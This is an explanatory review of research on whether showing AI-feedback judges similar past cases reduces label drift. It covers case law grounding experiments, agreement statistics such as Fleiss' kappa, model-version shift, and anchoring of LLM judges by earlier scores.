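# Do retrieved past cases reduce label drift in AI feedback? The experiments and how to read them

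## AI feedback, label drift and how past cases are shown to a judge

In AI feedback, a language model applies a written principle to outputs and returns labels or preferences, which developers use to train or evaluate another model. The written principle (the *principle text*) can be a clause of a long "constitution", a safety policy or a single sentence. The *judge* is the model or person that assigns the label. In AI feedback the judge is a language model, but much of what researchers know about inconsistent judges comes from studying human annotators.

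Label drift occurs when similar cases receive different labels, over time or between judges, even though the text of the principle stays the same. One proposed remedy, borrowed from the courts, is to show the judge similar past cases, or *precedents*, before it decides, usually with their recorded decisions. This may give judges a shared reading of the principle, or it may only make them copy past decisions, and the labels can look much the same either way.

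### From a principle to a trained model

The best-known form of AI feedback is Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps. People first write the principles. A model trained to be helpful then answers potentially harmful requests, a copy of it criticises each answer using a randomly chosen principle, and the model revises the answer. After several rounds, a new model trains on the revisions. In the second phase, the new model writes pairs of responses, and a judge model picks the one that better follows a randomly chosen principle. These choices are then used for reinforcement learning. The judge's preferences replace human harmlessness labels, according to *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026). The same paper mentions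 a comparison in which preferences from an off-the-shelf model worked about as well as human feedback on summarization and dialogue.

Developers can also break a constitution into many small questions. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 rubric items and used 89 of them in their experiments. A model scored candidate responses on each item and separately ranked the same candidates. The researchers fitted weights so that the weighted sum of scores predicted the rankings, adjusted some of the weights, and fine-tuned the model on the best-scoring response to each prompt. The judge's interpretation of the constitution affects both the scores and the rankings, so a change in that interpretation would change the reward even if the constitution's text stayed the same.

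For example, suppose the principle is "A response must not help someone watch another person without that person's knowledge," and three past cases are on file.

- The flatmate case: a user asks how to hide a camera in the kitchen of a shared flat, and the response explains how. Recorded decision: violates.
- The child case: a mother asks how to see where her nine-year-old's phone is. The child knows about it, and the response explains how. Recorded decision: complies.
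- The laptop case: an employer asks how to log what staff type on company laptops. One line of the staff handbook mentions "monitoring", and the response explains how. Recorded decision: violates.

In a new case, a woman wants to set up a camera in the kitchen of her father, who has dementia, and the response explains how. She told him about the camera last week, but he has forgotten. He has "knowledge" of it if the word means having been told, but not if it means being aware now, and the principle doesn't define the word. The label determines whether training moves the model toward helping her ("complies") or away from it ("violates").

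### What counts as label drift

Labels can change for reasons other than drift. If someone edits the principle to read "without that person's consent", the father's case may well deserve a different label, and the old labels need to be rechecked. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) addresses this situation. A computer relabels the old data where it can apply the revised definition directly, and people review only the cases the revision leaves ambiguous.

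Labels can also shift because the world changes. If camera makers started fitting a loud recorded announcement to every device, later requests would involve people who do know about the camera, and a judge whose reading of the text hadn't changed would choose "complies" more often. Relabeling the same cases under the same text helps tell these causes apart. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines whether the judge or the system under evaluation has changed. The researchers deliberately changed the judge in some experiments, swapping in a smaller model under the same scoring prompt in one and keeping the model but making the prompt stricter in another. Only the swap is label drift in the strict sense, since a stricter prompt is a new text.

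Label drift is harder to assess when norms shift. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) points out that an online community's standards change as its membership does, often with no change to the written guidelines. The labels then drift by definition, but the community may want them to change.

Some variation is noise. Language models usually sample their answers, so the same model can label the same case differently a minute later. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with 310 refund and claim requests that one of them had written to be close calls. They gave each one to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash four times without precedents, and on 65 of them the model approved in some tries and denied in others. Anyone comparing March labels with September labels has to subtract this noise first.

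### Where drift comes from

Vague wording allows the same case to be labeled in different ways. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) describes how incomplete or ambiguous guidelines lead crowd workers to interpret a concept differently. Models also differ in how they apply vague rules. For 20 of 56 rules that He and colleagues adapted from Anthropic's constitution, a panel of five judge models failed to agree on more than half of the scenarios. But vagueness alone does not make labels change over time. A single judge that always took "knowledge" to mean "was told" would not drift, however vague the rule. Drift also requires something that changes which reading is applied.

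With human judges, label drift often comes from staff turnover. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined in the third round and marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while the two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. Exact agreement in that round fell to 0.39. This is a single case, but if the newcomer had taken over the labelling at that point, the data would have shown a doubling of stigma that never happened. Delay between annotators may also matter. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.98 for tweets that different people labelled within a minute of one another. Kappa is an agreement score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. For tweets labelled more than a day apart, it was 33 points lower. The delays were longest in the later batches,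 when academic pressure spread the annotators' work over weeks, so the passage of time is only one possible cause.

The counterpart for AI feedback is a new model version. Providers replace models within months (Anthropic released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026, according to *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026)), and a threshold fitted to one version has to hold for the next. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested what happens when it does not by having older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same rubric. The newer Qwen was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the selection changed when the researchers took the top 30% under each version. It still wrote a different justification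 for each proposal. Simple recalibration can correct a judge that has become uniformly more lenient, but not one that has stopped distinguishing between proposals.

Zhang and Yang also gave the old and new versions identical packets of facts about each proposal, to test whether a difference in knowledge caused the gap. The packets hardly narrowed it, and the test ruled out an effect of 0.143 standard deviations or more. So giving two judges the same extra material does not by itself bring their judgments closer. However, the packets contained no past decisions, and a past decision points to an answer much more directly than a fact does.

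The model version can also change without notice, because some vendors' model names are aliases that can later point to a different model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) checked for this by having every judge re-score the same twelve essays at intervals during data collection.

The last source is the judge's own idea of the concept, which can shift during labelling. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) called this concept evolution in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed it in nine practitioners grading a language model's outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered their criteria by grading. They refined the criteria as they went and even went back to change earlier grades. Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, in *Agile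 Deliberation*, interviewed content moderation experts and found that people, professionals included, often start from a vague idea of a category and work it out case by case.

One person's labels can change a lot over weeks or months. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven functions, then repeat the task twice, with five weeks to ten months between rounds. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places (kappa between 0.47 and 0.73) but reproduced the labels poorly (0.17 to 0.29). The expert had invented the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity with it doesn't explain the poor agreement. But the study tested only one person, and the scheme consisted of seven bare names such as "contact" and "exchange", which is vaguer than most policies.

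The mix of cases can also shift a judge's labels. In the experiment in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, participants widened the category of mental illness when clear symptoms became rarer, although the effects were small. The shift doesn't reliably go in that direction. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* cites earlier work in which rarity typically made observers more reluctant to report a target, and a newer finding of the opposite. A pipeline that works will make violations rarer, which could shift the labels of human judges who oversee AI feedback.

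A language model that receives each case in a fresh call carries nothing over from one label to the next, so its concept can shift in this way only if its prompt includes past cases.

### How a past case reaches the judge

The system needs a *case store*, which holds the facts of past cases and usually their recorded decisions. When a new case comes in, the system turns it into a query, often just the text of the case. It ranks the stored cases by similarity to the query and places the top *k*, a small number, in the judge's prompt.

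Keyword ranking commonly uses a formula called BM25, which gives a stored case credit for each query word it contains. Words that are rare in the store earn more credit, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a correction for length keeps long cases from ranking higher just because they contain more words. The alternative is to rank by embedding distance. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meaning get similar lists, and the system picks the cases whose lists are closest to the query's. Chen and Zhang used embedding distance and remark that a generic off-the-shelf embedding can be good enough.

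For the father with dementia, the two methods could easily disagree. Matching on the words "camera" and "kitchen" would retrieve the flatmate case, which was decided "violates". An embedding might rank the child case first, since both concern a relative in someone's care, and that case was decided "complies". With *k* = 1, the search method would determine which of these opposite rulings the judge sees, even though the principle text is the same. Neither method checks whether a recorded decision was right, or whether the cases are alike in the fact the principle depends on (here, what the watched person knows). The store also grows, so the same case judged again in six months may retrieve different precedents, and retrieval could itself cause drift.

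Designs differ in what the judge does with the retrieved cases. In Yao and colleagues' design, a lookup tool returns three precedents, each a short fact sheet followed by a decision line, and the model then decides freely under the written policy. In Chen and Zhang's case law grounding, the precedents are binding because the judge only marks which retrieved cases apply, and the system computes the label from the decisions in those cases.

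Chen and Zhang also varied *k* from 1 to 15. Their tasks were keeping or removing Reddit comments and rating the toxicity of social media posts, and they measured accuracy against each group's own decisions or ratings. They found no value of *k* that suited every group. Accuracy levelled off around *k* = 3 for one group of toxicity raters and around 5 for a coronavirus forum, and it was still rising at 10 for a games forum. Differences between neighbouring values were not statistically significant. Very small values gave erratic results, partly because when only one or two cases are retrieved, sometimes none has the outcome the group chose, so selecting among them cannot produce the right label.

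### Agreement, accuracy and faithfulness to the text

Precedents could make a judge's labels more consistent but less accurate. The content analyst Klaus Krippendorff distinguished three kinds of reliability, which *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) summarises: stability (the same annotator gives the same answer again later), reproducibility (different annotators give the same answer) and accuracy (the answers match a given standard). Stability and reproducibility are forms of agreement, so labels can have both and still be wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that chains of model judges can become consistent with one another while moving away from human judgement.

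*Accuracy* is measured against a reference answer, so its meaning depends on who supplied that answer. Chen and Zhang use a community's own decisions, so a high score means the judge has matched the community's habits. Yao and colleagues had three people read the written policy and agree on an answer for 40 of the study's requests, so a high score there means the judge has matched those people's reading of the rule. A judge could do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

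*Faithfulness to the text* is how far the label depends on what the principle says, which can be tested by changing the principle. If "consent" replaces "knowledge" in the invented example, the child case is no longer an easy guide to the father's, because a man with advanced dementia may be unable to consent to anything. A judge that reads the principle should at least sometimes change its label, unlike one that copies the nearest ruling. Three judges that copied the nearest ruling from the same case store would agree perfectly, and they would also be accurate if the stored decisions happened to be good.

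The usual measure of agreement among three or more judges is Fleiss' kappa. Raw agreement flatters judges, because two people who toss coins will match half the time, and kappa takes this out:

κ = (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

P is the share of pairs of judges who agree, averaged over the cases. Pe is the share expected by chance, which Fleiss' version computes from the pooled votes of all judges. (Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, uses each annotator's own label frequencies, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains.) Suppose three judges label the four example cases afresh:

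| Case | Votes for "violates" | Votes for "complies" | Agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatmate | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Child | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Laptop | 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Father | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 |

P is the average of 1, 1, 1/3 and 1/3, or 0.667. Six of the twelve votes are "violates" and six are "complies", so Pe, the probability that two votes drawn at random match, is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Kappa is (0.667 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.33, which means the judges' agreement is a third of the way from chance to perfect.

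Kappa depends heavily on the mix of cases. If all three judges voted "complies" on three easy cases and two of them did on a fourth, P would rise to 0.833, but eleven of the twelve votes would be "complies" and Pe would be 0.847. Kappa would be −0.09, slightly worse than chance, even though only one vote differed from the rest. A comparison of judges with and without precedents therefore has to use the same cases in both arms. It should also report the share of each label, because kappa doesn't show the direction of a disagreement. The annotator who found twice as much stigma as her colleagues and one who found half as much could produce the same low score.

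### The kind of evidence that exists

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tracks the labels from an AI feedback pipeline over months and compares those made with precedents to those made without. The closest test, by Yao and colleagues, uses a written policy, borderline requests and retrieved precedents. But the requests concern refunds and claims, each decision is a single model call, and no model trains on the results. Chen and Zhang studied content moderation and toxicity rating, with 95 human participants as well as language models. Other relevant experiments cover answer scoring and the amounts juries award.

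Most of these experiments compare conditions side by side over a short period. They can show that precedents bring labels closer together or shift them in a particular direction. We can only guess from related results whether the effect would last through a change of annotators or model version. Zhang and Yang found that shared facts barely narrowed the gap between versions, which is a reason to be cautious in guessing.

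## The view that past decisions settle what the rules leave open

Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington argue that written rules alone cannot make judges consistent on social questions such as what counts as toxic. They write that people interpret abstract rules differently in borderline cases, and that rules detailed enough to prevent this are too complex to apply. Newcomers to Wikipedia struggle with the site's many policy pages, and a leaked set of Facebook's internal manuals ran to more than 1,400 pages. Some criteria are also never written down, because everyone in the community takes them for granted.

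With a past decision to consult, the judge can ask whether a comment resembles a particular comment that moderators removed, which is a narrower question than whether it is "uncivil". Chen and Zhang expect people to differ less over such comparisons than over abstract words. The comparison also leaves a record of the precedents behind a label, so someone who objects to the label can look them up and dispute either the choice of precedents or the decisions recorded with them.

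The idea comes from the courts. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes how a legal rule's meaning becomes clearer as judges apply it to varied facts. It also points out that precedents can support several rules equally well, and judges then have to choose among those rules on grounds such as justice or policy. Caputo, a researcher at Oxford, discloses that he has begun working with the Washington group since writing the essay.

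The invented camera cases have this problem. All three past decisions fit the rule that someone must have properly informed the person being watched. The mother informed her child, nobody informed the flatmate, and one line in a staff handbook hardly counts as properly informing the staff. But the decisions also fit the rule that the person must know about the watching while it happens. The father's case gets "complies" under one rule and "violates" under the other.

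More cases might settle the question, if someone supplies them. A developer with a new policy has no past decisions to draw on, unlike an online community with years of moderation decisions. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to build a case store in advance. The researchers collected 33 questions that people might ask an AI system about the law. In six workshops, 20 legal experts named the facts that determine what kind of answer is appropriate. For a mobile-game company asking about its legal strategy, these included whether children play the games and whether advertisers also collect data. GPT-4 then used these facts to write variations of the questions. In the method's last step, crowd workers rate how appropriate different kinds of response would be. The researchers intend the case store to complement a constitution, and Chen and Zhang also see rules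 and cases as complementary.

### Retrieve, select, derive

Chen and Zhang call their method case law grounding. It has three steps.

1. **Retrieve.** The system finds the stored cases most similar to the new one.
2. **Select.** The judge marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as not applying. A case is a precedent if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision.
3. **Derive.** The system takes the most common recorded decision among the marked precedents and makes it the label.

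In the 2025 version of the method, the closest retrieved case breaks a tie. If the judge marks nothing, that case determines the label.

Suppose the system retrieves all three camera cases for the father. A judge who marks only the child case gets "complies", and one who marks the flatmate and laptop cases gets "violates". Marking the flatmate and child cases produces a tie, so the label depends on which of them the search ranked higher. The judge never has to define "knowledge", but still has to interpret the principle while choosing precedents, because deciding whether the father is like the child means deciding whether it is enough that someone told him.

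The number of retrieved cases, *k*, determines how far the precedents bind the judge. With *k* = 1, the judge has no influence, because the label is the closest case's decision whether or not the judge marks that case. With a large *k*, the retrieved cases usually include both outcomes, so the judge can reach either one by choosing suitable precedents.

Chen and Zhang measured this with an "oracle", an imaginary judge who picks a precedent with the right decision if the search has retrieved one. The oracle's accuracy came close to perfect as *k* grew. Their 2025 experiment used *k* = 15, and at that size a "binding" precedent constrains a judge much less than the word suggests. The prompts also showed language models the decision recorded for each case, so a model that already favoured one label could pick the precedents that led to it.

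### The 2023 experiment

Chen and Zhang first tested the method on 156 crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In one task, on moral judgement, workers read posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Workers judged whether the poster was at fault, and the reference answer was the verdict forum members had reached by voting. In the other task, workers decided whether to keep or remove comments from various Reddit communities, and the reference answer was what the moderators had done.

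Some workers saw the community's written guidelines and others saw retrieved past cases. Each task had 48 new cases in eight groups of six, and five workers judged each group under each condition.

Chen and Zhang chose cases on which copying past verdicts did badly, because easy cases would have made the method look better than it is. If a new post closely resembles ten old posts with the same verdict, anyone can get it right by copying that verdict. On each set of 48 cases, copying the verdict of the nearest past case was right at most half the time, and so was copying the majority verdict of the ten nearest.

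| | Moral judgement, rules | Moral judgement, cases | Moderation, rules | Moderation, cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: accuracy | 49.6% | 59.2% | 50.8% | 61.7% |
| People: median Fleiss' kappa | −0.132 | 0.131 | −0.105 | 0.328 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo: accuracy | 62.5% | 87.5% | 70.8% | 93.8% |

Both tasks had two possible answers, so people working from the rules did about as well as they would have by guessing. Precedents raised accuracy by 9.6 and 10.9 points. Only the moderation gain was statistically significant (p = 0.027, compared with 0.063 for moral judgement). The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two methods were equally good, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

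Agreement rose in both tasks, from slightly below chance to somewhat above it. Any one group's kappa is unreliable because the group judged only six cases. By the standard formula, five people judging six cases by coin toss would get kappas with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The medians vary less, and the increases of 0.263 and 0.433 are large by comparison.

The language model gained more than the people did. With precedents, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 45 of the 48 moderation cases right, while copying would have got at most 24 right. Chen and Zhang suggest that the model may have seen material from these Reddit communities in training, although they don't expect it to have seen the decisions. Having seen that material would presumably also help the model when it was given rules, so it doesn't easily explain the gap between the two conditions.

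For AI feedback, the larger limitation is that Chen and Zhang measured only the model's accuracy. They did not test whether precedents also make models more consistent, so the evidence on agreement comes entirely from people.

### The 2025 experiment

Crowd workers on Mechanical Turk may know nothing about the communities whose decisions they are trying to match. For the 2025 version, Chen and Zhang recruited people from the groups themselves. Thirty-five Reddit users, recruited through advertisements, decided whether to keep or remove comments on r/Coronavirus, r/Games or r/AmItheAsshole. (In the earlier version, the r/AmItheAsshole task was to say who was at fault.) Another 60 participants, from the crowd-work platform Prolific, rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. Some had been targets of toxic content online, and others had only seen it. The reference answer was the average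 rating that people with the same experience had given in an older dataset, rounded to a whole number.

All the gains in this table are over the rules condition, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Group | People, binding precedents | People, precedents shown but not binding | GPT-4 Turbo, binding precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, never targeted | +16.7 (p = 0.010) | not significant (p = 0.635) | +23.6 (p = 0.004) |
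| Toxicity, targeted | +19.1 (p = 0.019) | not significant (p = 0.360) | +20.8 (p = 0.006) |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 (p = 0.045) | not significant (p = 0.458) | +23.9 (p = 0.011) |
| r/Games | +16.0 (p = 0.029) | not significant (p = 0.266) | +32.9 (p = 0.006) |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (p = 0.721) | +20.0 (p = 0.020) | +10.6 (p = 0.229) |

Binding precedents helped both people and the model in four of the five groups. On a further set of cases that only the model judged, the gains were significant in all six groups, including r/AmItheAsshole (+13.3 points). Chen and Zhang had been unable to find human participants for the sixth group, people who had never seen toxic content.

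The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Some of these numbers rest on very few decisions. The r/Coronavirus participants all judged the same ten comments, and Chen and Zhang aimed for three people per condition. With three people, a gain of 23.3 points is seven decisions out of thirty. The model's gain on that forum also fell from 23.9 points to 9.2 on the further set.

A more serious problem for AI feedback is that, in both experiments, the people and models who saw precedents did not see the rules. Both compare cases with rules, whereas an AI feedback pipeline would add cases to a principle the judge already has. The experiments therefore cannot show whether precedents help a judge interpret a text. Rewriting r/Games' guidelines would not have changed the labels in the case condition, so those labels score zero on faithfulness to the text by design.

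The choice of reference answers also gave the precedents an advantage. In the Reddit task, the precedents and the decisions that participants had to match came from the same communities' moderators, so the precedents contained information about those moderators' habits that the guidelines lacked. The advantage was greater in the toxicity task. Chen and Zhang chose the groups because they rate posts differently, but gave all of them the same list of rules, so only the precedents showed how a particular group rates. A label derived from precedents is also always a rounded group average, like the reference answer. A person rating freely might give a post a 5, which a group average reaches only if nearly everyone in the group does the same.

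Chen and Zhang aimed to reproduce a community's decisions, and none of this is a flaw for that purpose. For a developer who wants labels to follow a constitution, matching past labels helps only to the extent that those labels followed it.

### When precedents are shown but do not bind

Case law grounding shows the judge similar cases and also stops the judge from making the final decision. To separate these two effects, Chen and Zhang also asked participants to make their own decision after marking the precedents. Each participant thus produced two labels for the same case, one derived from the marked precedents and one chosen freely.

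In the 2023 experiment, Chen and Zhang found that the free decisions were 53.7% accurate in moral judgement and 47.9% in moderation, compared with 59.2% and 61.7% for the derived labels. The moderation workers would have been right about 14 percentage points more often if they had followed the precedents they had just marked as relevant. In 2025, non-binding precedents brought no detectable gain over rules in four of the five groups, as the table shows.

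Chen and Zhang conclude that showing people similar cases is not enough. They explain that making the cases binding helps because it removes the variation caused by each annotator's subjectivity. Caputo cites a similar view from the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, for whom a system of precedent is essentially one in which judges must sometimes follow decisions they disagree with.

The 2025 evidence is weaker than its non-significant results suggest, because a moderate gain could easily have gone undetected with so few participants. The p-values are for comparisons of each method with the rules, not of the two ways of using precedents with each other, so one method can reach significance and the other miss it even if they differ very little. The 2023 figures are more persuasive because the gap in moderation is large and comes from the same people judging the same cases.

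The 2025 result was reversed on r/AmItheAsshole, where participants gained 20 points when they decided freely and a non-significant 3.3 when the precedents bound them. Chen and Zhang suspect that the length and detail of the cases explain this. A search is more likely to pick up accidental similarities between long texts, and even a relevant case may have depended on a detail that the new case lacks. A judge who is free to decide can learn from such a case without adopting its outcome. Cases in AI feedback are often long too, since each contains a request and a full response, so this exception may be a better guide to them than the four groups where binding worked.

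This comparison is missing for language models. In 2025, Chen and Zhang could not fit all the precedents into one prompt, so they had the model assess each precedent separately and derived the label from its answers. In 2023, the model wrote its own final decision, but the example answers in the prompt showed it how to count the precedents' decisions and follow the majority.

Neither version tests the simplest way to use precedents in AI feedback, which is to put them in the judge's prompt and let the judge decide. The results for people may not carry over to models. Chen and Zhang's participants often departed from the precedents when they could, but *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports that a model's decisions shift toward the recorded ones even when it is free to decide otherwise.

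### Agreement by construction

If the method works because past decisions bind the judges, the rise in kappa is hard to interpret. Suppose five judges receive the same retrieved cases, and the system assigns each judge the majority decision from those cases. The majority is "violates" for half of the new cases and "complies" for the other half. All five judges always have the same label, so P is 1, Pe is 0.5, and kappa is (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1.

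Now suppose that every recorded decision was wrong. The five judges still agree on every case, and kappa is still 1, but accuracy is zero. Kappa can't distinguish between the two situations, and in neither of them did anyone have to understand the principle. (If every case had the same majority, Pe would also be 1 and kappa would be undefined.)

Chen and Zhang can reply that their judges were not in this position. Each worker chose which cases to mark, and kappas of 0.131 and 0.328 are far below 1. But people who choose precedents freely can also agree without a shared understanding. Suppose the system retrieves ten cases and each worker marks three of them at random. If six of the ten have the same decision, that decision is the majority in two thirds of the random draws, so different workers will tend to reach the same label. The table gives the resulting kappa for a large set of cases,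 half leaning each way.

| Retrieved cases with the majority decision | Chance that three random picks produce it | Kappa between workers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 67% | 0.11 |
| 7 of 10 | 82% | 0.40 |
| 8 of 10 | 93% | 0.75 |

The kappas from the 2023 experiment fall within this range, so workers could have agreed this much without interpreting the rules or the cases the same way. Real workers presumably did not mark cases at random, and the actual splits among the retrieved cases may have been different.

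Two further results from 2023 make a shared reading less likely. First, Chen and Zhang measured whether workers agreed on *which* cases were precedents, a measure they had proposed as a way to see whether judges share their reasoning as well as their conclusions. The median kappas were −0.042 for moral judgement and −0.067 for moderation, so the workers agreed no better than chance. (Workers in the rules condition agreed no better on which rules applied, with −0.128 and −0.097.) Second, workers agreed much less on their free decisions than on the derived labels. They made the free decisions after reading the precedents, so if the precedents had given them a common understanding, those decisions should have agreed as well.

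The workers could have agreed poorly on precedents even if they understood the cases alike. Chen and Zhang note that each worker had to decide how similar was similar enough, and made many more of these small judgements than final decisions. Two people can also share a reading and support it with different cases, as lawyers on the same side often do. Still, the low kappas make the agreement on labels poor evidence that the workers understood the cases alike.

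Accuracy is a better defence of the method than agreement. Random picking can produce agreement, but it shouldn't give many right answers on cases where copying is right no more than half the time. Workers with precedents were right about 60% of the time, so their choices seem to have been better than random picking.

This defence is weaker for people than it looks, because Chen and Zhang counted ties among the nearest cases as errors. If the majority of the ten nearest cases had been right on 24 of the 48 new cases, wrong on 14 and tied on 10, someone who followed the majority and tossed a coin for the ties would get 29 right on average, or 60%. The workers may have done no better than this method, depending on how many ties there were.

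Ties cannot explain the language model's results. Even if copying had failed only because of ties, breaking them by coin toss would have raised copying's accuracy to no more than 75% on average, and GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 87.5% and 93.8%. The model must have been choosing among the precedents with some skill. It may have compared the facts well, or it may have predicted the community's decision well and marked the cases whose recorded decisions matched.

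In the 2025 experiment, Chen and Zhang drew the cases at random instead of selecting hard ones. For comparison, they plotted the accuracy of a judge who marks every retrieved case as a precedent, which is the same as copying the nearest neighbours. Any difference between this line and the real judges' accuracy comes from the judges' own choices. But the reported gains, 16.0 to 23.3 points for people and 20.8 to 32.9 for the model, are over the rules, so they include whatever the stored decisions would have achieved without a judge.

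The effect of *k* is also less certain than it might appear. Chen and Zhang showed everyone 15 retrieved cases and calculated the results for smaller values of *k* by discarding any marks on the more distant cases. A judge who saw only three cases might have marked them differently. On r/AmItheAsshole, people's accuracy rose with *k* and then fell, although not significantly.

A developer who only wants similar cases to get similar labels might not mind if agreement is mechanical. Copying stored decisions works well for that purpose, and would still work when an annotator leaves or a new model version arrives, as long as the stored decisions and the search stay the same. Chen and Zhang value precedent partly because people want similar cases to have similar outcomes.

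But the store will soon change. To keep up with a community's changing values, Chen and Zhang suggest retiring precedents that judges rarely cite and letting judges flag decisions they disagree with. Each change could cause label drift, and the developer would have to look for the cause in the store because the text of the principles would be the same.

Neither experiment could show whether the judges also interpret the principle the same way, because everyone who judged a case saw the same recorded decisions. Judges who worked from separate case stores could not agree merely by copying the same rulings.

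## The view that earlier verdicts bias the judge

Some researchers would prefer that the judge see no earlier verdicts. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), which studies how earlier messages in a conversation affect a language model's judgements, recommends a fresh conversation for every item when a wrong label would have serious consequences. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) recommends leaving irrelevant earlier scores out of the prompt wherever the workflow permits. An earlier verdict can be wrong, and a judge that sees it may repeat the mistake. If several judges see it, they may all repeat the mistake, and their agreement is then weaker evidence that the label is right.

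Suppose the child case from the invented camera example was wrongly recorded as "complies" when it should have been "violates". Three judges without precedents might split over the father with dementia, and the developer would learn from the split that the principle is unclear. If all three had seen the child case, they might all answer "complies", and the developer would have no reason to look at the case again.

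### What agreement is worth

Statisticians measure the loss of independence with an effective number of judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges count as ten if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), and as one if they all fail on exactly the same cases (ρ = 1).

Language models score poorly on this measure even when they see no earlier verdict. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost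 never have been unanimously wrong. Kohli chose many pairs that people disagree about, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no less correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs from a general benchmark, the models were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation of their errors was 0.56. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, which is closer to AI feedback, accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. The three judges, though from different companies, therefore provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges would.

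Neither study measured what a shared precedent would add, but a small calculation shows what to expect. Suppose three judges choose between "violates" and "complies", and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The system then shows all three the same precedent, and each judge has a 50% chance of copying the precedent's decision.

| | No precedent | Precedent's decision fits 90% of new cases | Precedent's decision fits 70% of new cases |
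|---|---|---|---|
| One judge is right | 80% | 85% | 75% |
| The majority is right | 89.6% | 91.0% | 78.6% |
| All three agree | 52.0% | 68.5% | 59.5% |
| Unanimous labels that are wrong | 1.5% | 3.3% | 11.0% |
| Effective number of judges | 3 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

Agreement rises whether the precedents make the judges better or worse. Even with the good precedents, a unanimous label is twice as likely to be wrong as before, so a developer who doesn't check unanimous labels would let more errors through.

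The argument is weaker for a panel of current models than for this invented one, because a panel that starts at 1.4 effective votes has little independence to lose. If the developer uses a single judge model, the loss of independence doesn't arise, and the only question is whether the earlier verdict makes that judge's labels better or worse.

### An earlier score for the same answer

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested what happens when a judge sees a score that an answer supposedly received in an earlier round. They used 20 fixed texts, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Another model had written the texts to be competent but unexceptional. Eight judge models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance, under three prompt conditions:

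- The prompt contained only the task, the answer and the scoring guide.
- The prompt also described the answer as a revision.
- The prompt described the answer as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score.

The researchers drew the prior score at random from between 0 and 3.99, so it was unrelated to the quality of the text, but they didn't tell the judge this. They used four temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model samples its answers) and made 100 calls for each combination. Of the 192,000 evaluations they attempted, 185,271 produced a usable score.

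Kapetanovic and colleagues define the total effect as the judge's score when the prompt includes the prior score, minus its score with the plain prompt. The effect was negative for seven of the eight models, with 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its scores most, by 0.71 points, while GPT-4.1 lowered them by 0.41 and Llama 3.3 70B by only 0.025. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear effect. Even a small shift can change whether an answer is accepted if its score is near the threshold. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22.3 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14.4.

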